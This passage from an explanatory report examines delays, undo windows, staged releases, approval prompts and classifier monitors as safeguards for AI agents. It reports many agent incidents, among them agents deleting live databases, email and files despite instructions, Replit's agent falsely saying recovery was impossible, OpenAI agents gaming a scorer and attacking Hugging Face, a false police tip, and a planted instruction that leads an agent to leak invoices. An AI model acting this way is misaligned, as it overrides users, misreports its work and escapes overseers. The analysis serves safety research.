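It is also doubtful that searching for a way to undo actions produced the gains. Kang and colleagues tested a version for the airline with almost no usable reversal rules, so it refused nearly every change. It gained 0.087 with one of the weaker models, against 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. A weak agent that often changes bookings it should leave alone may do better under any strict rule. POLAR also never ran its reversing sequences, so the tests don't show whether they would have worked.

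The task score is a poor measure of safety. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the benchmarks it reviews count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, even if the agent left no way to reverse it. POLAR blocked 1,745 actions, but none has an independent label showing whether it would have done harm.

### When the user changes their mind

A user can also want an action undone because they have changed their mind. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study agents that receive new instructions partway through a task, and classify the agents' actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. They call actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, idempotent. This term can mislead, because it usually means that repeating an action has no further effect, which is also true of deleting a record.

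Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would put an email that discloses something to an outsider in R4. Both can be right, because a correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a dinner, but not if it contained a password. The class depends on what the message says and who received it, so a single label for "send email" will often be wrong.

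*Revisable by Design* mainly argues that an agent's flexibility is limited by how reversible its past actions are. If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action, someone has to bear the burden of compensating for that action. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, no agent can fully satisfy the instruction. These limits follow almost directly from the definitions, but they matter in practice. A better model cannot recall a settled payment, but a better tool might allow cancellation, and a better plan might leave the payment until last.

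Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far back to go. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, keeps everything before it, reverses what it can from that point on, and plans the rest again. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, an AI judge scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Response to the new instruction | Average quality | Completed steps thrown away |
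|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Going back to the earliest conflict performed about as well as starting again and wasted far less work. But the tools were simulated, so every compensating step was available on demand, and each new instruction contradicted the first compensable action. Going back to the earliest conflict can also waste good work, because the agent reverses later bookings even if they still suit the user.

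Zhai and colleagues calculate the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and infer from it a minimum expected number of costly actions. With nine harmless tools and one payment tool, the share is 0.9, so by their method a run of 20 steps should include at least two payments on average. But the risk depends on how often the agent uses each tool, which this share doesn't measure. The agent might pay once, never, or at every step.

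### Waiting until the facts are confirmed

An irreversible action is especially risky when it rests on something nobody has checked. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk for agents that share a memory, where one agent's hasty note can lead another to pay a refund. Suppose an agent looks up order 841 and notes that it qualifies for a refund. MemTX, a program between the agents and their memory, marks the note as tentative. While a note is tentative, MemTX blocks refunds, outgoing emails and other irreversible calls, but lets reversible ones run.

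The agent then asks MemTX to commit the note. MemTX checks that either the agent is confident enough or the source is highly trusted, that the information has not expired, that it does not conflict with a better or newer record, and that nobody has withdrawn a record it depends on. If the note passes, the refund can go ahead. This is staged commitment without a minimum wait or a human reviewer, so the whole process may take seconds. It can prevent errors that the checks detect, but people have little time to notice any others.

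Li and colleagues tested nine methods, including their own program, MemTX, with five models on 24 simulated refund cases. Only MemTX prevented every harmful refund with all five models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX completed every case, while another method that had matched it on ordinary tasks completed half and caused harm in a quarter. MemTX's lead over methods built for other purposes is unsurprising, because Li and colleagues designed the tests around the kinds of error it addresses.

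The main tests also used only the weaker of two gates. The stronger gate adds the requirement that at least one record in memory has passed the strictest level of confirmation. That record does not have to relate to the action, so a confirmed delivery address could help an unrelated refund pass the gate.

Harder tests exposed two ways around the checks. In one set of cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every model failed all of these cases under every method. MemTX can block such a summary if the agent declares where the information came from, but GPT-5.5 did not declare it. In the other set, the agent took an out-of-date note that MemTX had correctly rejected and resubmitted it in a new transaction, where it no longer counted as late. An agent can defeat a check this way without intending to if it treats a refusal as an obstacle.

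If a confirmed note later proves wrong, MemTX traces the records that depend on it and withdraws them or marks them for rebuilding. It can't recall a refund that has already gone out, so it only records the loss. MemTX also labels each tool permanently as reversible or irreversible, although a refund may be easy to cancel until it settles and impossible to cancel afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi account for this with an optional field in each registry entry that states how long an action can be undone. If a reversible-action window is longer than that period, the action can't be undone during the last part of the window.

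## Staged changes and approval prompts in coding agents

Staged commitment suits coding agents because a change to a program can exist as text before it affects anyone. This text, called a diff, lists the lines to remove and add. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where the agent submits all its work as diffs, which the owner can inspect, run, revise or reject. The agent has no permission to write to the live database or publish a page, so it can't skip the review.

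A shell command, an instruction to the operating system, is harder to review because its text may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, where the build instructions define "clean" differently, it also deletes the source code and its history.

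The program Caper lets a reviewer see a command's effects before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a separate AI model a short report of what changed. If that model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

### One database change from proposal to release

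Suppose a shop stores each customer's full name in one database column, and the owner asks an agent to split it into first and last names. A cautious team could stage the change like this:

1. **Dry run.** The agent writes a script for the change and runs it on a copy of the database. The system reports the effects, for example that 40,000 rows changed and no table disappeared.
2. **Review.** A person compares the script and the report with the request, and approves that exact script. If the agent edits it afterwards, it needs a new approval.
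3. **Limited release.** The script adds the two new columns to the live database but keeps the old one. A new version of the shop's software uses them for 5% of customers and keeps the old column up to date. If orders fail, the team moves those customers back to the old version.
4. **Full release.** Every customer moves to the new version. The team can still go back, because the old column is still there.
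5. **Removal.** The team deletes the old column. The moment before this step is the last point at which it can stop the change without losing data.

The old column has to stay during the limited release because all customers share one database, and the team cannot change its structure for only 5% of them. If the script deleted the old column at once, the team's last chance to stop the change would be the review, before any customer had tried the new version.

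In one of Caper's tests, a user asked for a database migration, and the command that ran it also deleted three tables. Claude Code's automatic check, which reads commands but does not observe their effects, allowed it. Caper's dry-run report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewing model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the migration that the user wanted.

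Caper runs each command once and then decides whether to keep the result, so the reviewer judges the change that will take effect. The shop's script runs twice, first as a dry run and then for the release, and the live data may change in between. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a similar problem with edits to code. When a file's text had shifted by one line, edits that relied on line numbers corrupted 99.1% of files, while edits that quoted the text to replace failed cleanly. A longer wait leaves more time for such shifts, so the system should check the change again just before it takes effect.

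### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly deleted the live database anyway, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change live data.

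The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway, and the rollback worked, according to a post that LatestLY reproduces. If a customer had believed the agent, they could have let a window for reversing an action run out.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a 20 July post quoted by NDTV. He said Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. He added that staging environments were on the way and that customers could restore a whole project with one click, according to The Stack. Replit was also developing a "planning-only" mode for discussing changes with the agent without risking live code, according to Fortune (2025).

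Separating the databases adds a stage, because the agent changes the development database and the live one changes only when the user publishes an update. A mistake can still reach customers at that step, and Replit's documentation warns that publishing some database changes needs careful planning to avoid downtime or lost data. Passwords and tokens must also be separate. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its agent found a token that worked on the live system.

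The planning-only mode replaces an instruction with a restriction the agent cannot ignore. Neither change comes with figures on how often Replit's agent destroyed data before and after, so the case supports the design but does not show how much it helps.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, gives a later figure of 97%.

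A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 995, or 99.5%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30, and these might include all five dangerous requests or none.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

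An approval prompt holds a command until someone answers, so these testers had as long as they wanted to review it. In the earlier formula, F(T), the share of errors that people notice in time, would be about 0.14 however long the wait. With the same coverage and stopping probability as before, about 8.8 of 10 harmful actions a day would get through.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so people protecting their own data may do better. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic was making the case for changing its product. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were obviously dangerous.

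Developers' own accounts suggest that they pay less attention to commands than to code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can't make up for this, because a command may delete data or disclose a password without leaving a trace in the diff.

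### What the reviewer sees

An approval prompt may leave out the facts that make an action dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

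Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
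| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Stating the consequence did not help when the danger depended on a chain of steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either of the last two displays. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a developer normally would, which probably kept them alert.

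People who read the log took the longest but did not make the fewest mistakes. Extra review time seems to help mainly when the reviewer has something useful to read.

Clearer displays can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In one task, people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. A redesigned display later helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

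### Amazon's senior reviewers

Amazon reportedly responded to a series of outages by requiring more experienced reviewers. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* reports that its main shopping site had an outage of about six hours in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes a mandatory meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the briefing note mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

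Junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on an internal email that the *Financial Times* obtained. Amazon disputes the link between incidents and AI-written code. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information.

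If Amazon is right about the cause, checking AI-written code for faults would not have prevented that outage, though a senior engineer might still have noticed that the information was wrong. The rule also depends on the author's rank and use of AI, which are only rough guides to risk. It would delay a junior engineer's small wording change but might not delay a senior engineer's irreversible database change.

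Senior engineers also have limited time, so the rule could overload them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a workflow can include a reviewer who sees too little, arrives too late or has no authority to stop the work. The rule's effect is unknown because the reports on Amazon don't cover whether outages became rarer after it was introduced.

### Would fewer prompts keep people's attention?

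Critics of approval prompts argue that they train people to click yes without reading. Nearly every request is harmless, so this almost always turns out well, and people keep doing it when a dangerous request arrives. Defenders reply that agents should ask less often, and only when it matters.

In Anthropic's Plan Mode, Claude Code shows its whole plan for the user to edit or approve before it does anything. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual approval requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but not that they catch more of the dangerous ones, since people often reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. A sensible plan can also include a command with an unexpected effect.

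*When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats the timing of prompts as a trade-off. Checking every step takes a fixed amount of time, while checking only at the end means the user may have to search a long way back for an error and then redo the work. The best interval therefore depends partly on how often the agent makes mistakes. This reasoning works for mistakes that someone can undo, but an irreversible action needs a check beforehand even if the agent is usually right.

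A controlled study gives evidence against relying on fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

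| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant set standing rules (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model's ten prompts included all seven excess actions, but people blocked no more of the excess actions than when they had to judge all 18 actions. The standing rules did worse mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions that came up. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

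The study can't rule out a benefit over longer periods, because 18 prompts are probably too few to cause the fatigue that builds up over hundreds. Some of the excess actions were also arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group let the agent do.

As users gain experience, they seem to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That can work well for file edits, which are easy to undo, but a deletion that takes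 nine seconds can finish before the user steps in.

Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API appear irreversible. If a system could identify these actions reliably, it could ask for approval only before taking them. But identifying them is difficult, and in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, asking only before high-severity actions missed 20 of 29 attack actions.

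### Letting a model approve

Anthropic mainly addresses approval fatigue by letting a model make most of the decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

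The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic counts these blocks as false alarms. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. A request to "clean up" a set of changes, for example, does not give permission to overwrite their history.

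In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People caught six commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. It argued that people were approving requests by reflex and that agents could work longer without interruptions. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to remove waits, since it reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

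Even so, Anthropic advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of his own coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams.

Wu, Chen and colleagues independently tested the same design, using the official Claude Code program but a different agent model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Their results therefore apply to the design more than to Anthropic's own service. Auto mode let harm through in 14.8% of 682 coding tasks in which a legitimate request would cause harm if the agent carried it out naively. It let harm through in 62.7% of another 102 tasks, where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Replacing the classifier with Caper reduced these figures to 10.0% and 6.9%.

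The 89% and 62.7% figures are compatible because the testers' commands were visibly dangerous, while the other commands hid their danger. The report of effects also reduced false alarms. Without it, Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones. With it, the model blocked 1.0%. The whole check usually took less than five seconds, so most of its advantage came from the information it gathered during the delay.

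### When the agent checks its own work

Giving the agent the same information works less well. A system called YoloFS showed the agent its file changes after each command and left it to undo any damage. Of the 102 tasks with hidden harm, 35.3% still ended in harm. The agent undid something in 66 tasks. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work, using seven models. On a set of command-line tasks, telling the agent at the start to check its own work raised the success rate by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points on average, though some models did worse. Having a separate model check the work, with the ability to run its own tests but not change anything, raised the success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 points and cost 13–25% more.

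These figures measure finished tasks, not prevented harm. Checking can also do damage. One agent instructed to check its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, and failed a task it had passed without those instructions. Checks that run during a pause should therefore be read-only or work on a copy.

Agents do better when they look for evidence that they are wrong. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, built a procedure called BlackSwan that holds back every action that would change something. The agent first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways it could be wrong, and only then looks for evidence, using read-only steps. If it confirms any suspicion, it drops the action and drafts another. Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the guests. Checking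 the bill and the invitation would support the agent's plan, but asking who might not have come could lead it to a message from a guest who cancelled.

On 417 difficult tasks in simulated apps, the agent succeeded 58% of the time without checks and 85% with BlackSwan. A rival method that looks for evidence in favour of the action reached 64%, or 70% by its creators' own figures. Oh and colleagues then varied two parts of the procedure separately, in runs where the model did less reasoning:

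| | Suspicions or conditions written down first | Formed during the check |
|---|---|---|
| Look for evidence against the action | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Look for evidence in favour | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for evidence against the action helped only when the agent had to write down its suspicions first. Otherwise, the agent may raise only doubts it expects to settle easily. On the three models that gained most, the procedure cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as running the agent without checks, and it rejected more than half of the actions it examined.

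A second model is not always a good reviewer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code written by other models. The lenient ones accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. None could tell good code from bad well enough to serve as the check. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers may have been more useful because they could run the software.

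Simple fixed rules can catch some errors with less effort. Althoubi tested a program that checks whether a shell command is valid before it runs. Across 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. But a valid command can still do serious damage. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was valid, so this kind of check would not have stopped it.

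## How often agents cause harm and how soon people notice

The examples so far used invented numbers: ten harmful actions a day and an average detection time of five hours. Real figures are scarce. The best evidence on how often agents cause harm comes from a laboratory test, and the evidence on how soon people notice comes from a handful of incidents that became public.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

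*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs, the agent did at least one thing its user had not authorised. The researchers were mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon.

The tasks come from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, found in news reports, online forums, legal documents and research. Each case became one task, and varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent produced 242 more. Every task has an instruction from the user, conditions for finishing, and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't cover. A run counts as a breach if the agent takes any listed action at any point, even if it doesn't finish the task or cause harm.

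In one task, the user asked the agent to find out why a program wouldn't compile and to consult a forum. The agent reported the correct fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The user had authorised it only to read the forum.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The simulated environment didn't block the forbidden actions, but the agent could always finish its task without them. The breach rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one setup of GLM 5.3. It was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%).

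Many of these breaches are trivial, such as adding an emoji reaction to the user's own code change. But 63.4% came from tasks in which the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Those breaches occurred in about 12% of all runs, which is closer to the rate of harmful actions that a delay is meant to reduce.

In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped nearly as often when doing so would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request, than when an attacker had planted instructions (23.5% against 17.6%). A hold triggered only by signs of an attack would therefore miss many breaches.

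Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. Asking is a kind of voluntary delay, so this is encouraging, but it may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to see. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action agents proposed, while real people approved many such actions in the experiments on approval prompts.

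Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. That holds for these 286 tasks, but probably not for everyday work, because the researchers built each task around a situation known to lead agents to overstep. Other features of the test lower the figure. The researchers counted only breaches listed in advance, and they limited each run to five minutes, whereas an agent that works all day has more chances to overstep. The 19.2% is most useful for comparing agents. An organisation that wants its own rate would have to count breaches in its own records.

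### Five incidents compared

Jer Crane noticed PocketOS's nine-second deletion within ten minutes. In the following incidents, detection took anywhere from moments to months:

| Incident | Time to do the harm | Time to notice | Did a stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Yue's agent deletes email, February 2026 | Still under way when she noticed | Almost none | Not from her phone, but apparently at her computer |
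| Agent deletes 48,218 files, September 2026 | 103 seconds | Unclear, probably short | Apparently not |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | More than two days from first contact between agents to the attack | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude sends police a false tip, July 2026 | One form | 72 days | No, but the tip went to spam |
| Claude enters an outside system during a test, January 2026 | Unclear | About seven months | No |

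Published incidents can't show how often agents make mistakes, because people report losses more readily than easy recoveries, as they do on Railway's support forum. Published incidents also leave out mistakes that nobody has found yet, which will have the longest detection times. The 44 cases behind the 19.2% study have the same bias because they came from public English-language sources. The incidents can still show what is possible, such as a mistake going undetected for 72 days.

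Nobody has rerun these incidents with a hold in place, so the judgements below about holds of one minute, one hour and two days are inferences.

### An inbox and a project folder

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed its material.

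The agent began deleting. From her phone, Yue told it to stop, but it kept deleting. She wrote on X, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini."

If each deletion had become final after one minute, Yue could have saved only the messages deleted in the last minute before she stopped the agent. A delay of one hour, or of two days, would almost certainly have saved them all, because she already knew what was happening. But she would have needed a way to cancel the deletions without going through the agent, which was not following her instructions. Many email services provide this with a trash folder that keeps deleted messages for weeks. If the agent used that folder, Yue could have restored her email afterwards.

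The only first-hand account of Claude Code deleting the 48,218 files is a developer's Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the files belonged to a live project and that the deletion took 103 seconds, or about 470 files a second. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent had written a cleanup script that mishandled junctions, which are links that make a folder appear in a second place on a Windows computer. The script also destroyed the local Git history, the developer's nearest backup, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reports that the agent then apologised and wrote "I broke something".

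Holding the script for two days before it ran would have achieved nothing unless someone had tested it in that time, since a fault in how a script treats links is easy to miss by reading. A period after the deletion in which it could be undone would have worked better, but one minute would have been too short. The deletion took 103 seconds, so at a steady pace about 20,000 files would have been permanently lost before it finished. An hour would probably have been enough, because the agent reported the damage itself, as long as the hold also covered the Git history.

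### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on the evening of 8 July one of them posted the first message on what became an unsanctioned message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

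Many of these agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to make the test's automatic scorer pass them anyway. On 11 July they began to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then.

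A hold of a minute or an hour would probably have changed little, unless someone had been watching. The effect of a two-day hold would have depended on what the system did with pending actions when a run ended. If it had held every connection to an outside company and cancelled those whose agents had stopped running, much of the attack might never have left OpenAI. If it had released them when the hold expired, the attack would have begun on 13 July instead. The hold would also have had to cover the route the agents took, which is doubtful because OpenAI had not expected them to reach one another. Agents in a test of this kind don't need to contact outside companies, so a ban would be more suitable than a delay.

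Messages appeared on the board for more than two days before the attack, and this probably matters more than any hold. Nagaraj and Lee's result that monitoring cannot prevent immediately irreversible harm applies only when the harm comes without warning. Here, someone reading the board on 9 July could have seen the warnings and switched the agents off.

### A false tip that nobody noticed for 72 days

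At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

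Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and took another nine days to tell the police, on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip until then. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

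A hold of one minute, one hour or two days would not have stopped the form. It would have gone out by 20 July with nobody aware of it. A hold could have helped only if a person or an automatic check had to approve each form and the system discarded any that were not approved. The spam marking in effect added such a stage at the receiving end, but Anthropic could not have counted on it, and the police have not explained why it happened.

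Fortune also mentions a case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. The model had presumably been told to stop there. If so, the pause before submission was only an instruction, much like Replit's code freeze.

### Errors that outlast the window

The January incident took even longer to find. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and, in July, disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside organisations' systems. The scan had missed a set of records, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth case, the January incident, which was by then seven months old and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

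Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents but no others as serious. One incident per 120 million records isn't a usable failure rate either, because about 98% of the records showed no sign of internet access and so offered little opportunity for such an incident.

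Searching old records also assumes they are accurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident.

Detection times of months break the curve used earlier, in which a 24-hour window caught 99% of errors. Suppose instead that 80% of errors come to light after an average of five hours, and the other 20% after an average of 100 days. With the same coverage and the same chance that a stop works, these are the results for ten harmful actions a day:

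| Length of window | Errors noticed in time | Harmful actions left per day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 80% | 3.2 |
| 48 hours | 80% | 3.1 |
| 30 days | 85% | 2.7 |

Lengthening the window from one day to thirty prevents only an additional 0.5 harmful actions a day. The split is invented, but any group of errors that nobody looks for will similarly limit the benefit of a longer window. A thirty-day delay may be practical for deleted files, which only take up storage, but it is useless for a message that someone needs to read today. Thirty days would also have been less than half the time Anthropic took to find the false tip.

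Shortening the detection time is usually better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could reduce the detection time for behaviour it recognises from months to moments. But it probably would not have flagged the Philadelphia tip, because that model was supposed to be using the web.

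### Harm from many small actions

A window for undoing actions usually starts separately for each one. If an agent does harm in many small steps, the earliest steps become final while the later ones are still reversible. For an agent that acts at a steady rate of r per day, and a person who notices D days after the first action, a window of T days (shorter than D) leaves this many actions that nobody can undo:

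r × (D − T)

Suppose an agent tidying a shared drive mistakes 50 documents a day for duplicates and deletes them, and someone notices after 30 days. If each deletion is held for two days, 50 × 28 = 1,400 of the 1,500 documents are already gone, even though the hold worked as designed. No single deletion would have alarmed a reviewer.

Reviewing actions before they run has a similar weakness, because each request looks harmless on its own. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and many of the early ones were questions or requests for help. A reviewer who could read 200 a day would need more than 350 days to read them all, and might still miss the plan they added up to. An agent can also disclose a secret in pieces. While answering suppliers' questions, it might tell one the budget and another the launch date, which together could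 reveal a secret that neither answer contained.

Limits on the size of an action fail in the same way. Besanson's purchasing system holds any order of €50,000 or more for a manager, but it would not hold any of ten €6,000 orders, which total €60,000. The agent might place those orders without trying to evade the rule, simply by buying parts as they run out.

The remedy is to count totals as well as single actions. The purchasing system could add up each agent's orders over a week and apply the hold once the total passes €50,000. Partnership on AI also recommends checks that work across steps, as well as before and during each action. For deletions, a system could start the recovery window for all documents when the task's last action finishes, so that the first document stays recoverable as long as the last. This helps when the task has an end, but an agent that runs continuously needs a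 limit on total deletions or a regular snapshot.

Limits on totals also produce false alarms. A limit of 100 deletions would have taken about a fifth of a second to pause the agent that deleted 48,218 files. But ordinary programming often involves deleting thousands of temporary files at once, so such a limit would add to approval fatigue. Excluding folders the computer can rebuild would reduce false alarms, but the limit would then need to check where links lead, because in the 48,218-file case a faulty script treated files in one place as if they belonged to another.

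## A trading halt and a blockchain timelock

Financial markets have dealt for years with programs that do harm through many small, fast actions. Exchanges respond with automatic pauses, some only seconds long. Some blockchain protocols, which are public programs that hold and move money, delay changes to their own code for days. Both kinds of delay have had successes and expensive failures.

### Five seconds in May 2010

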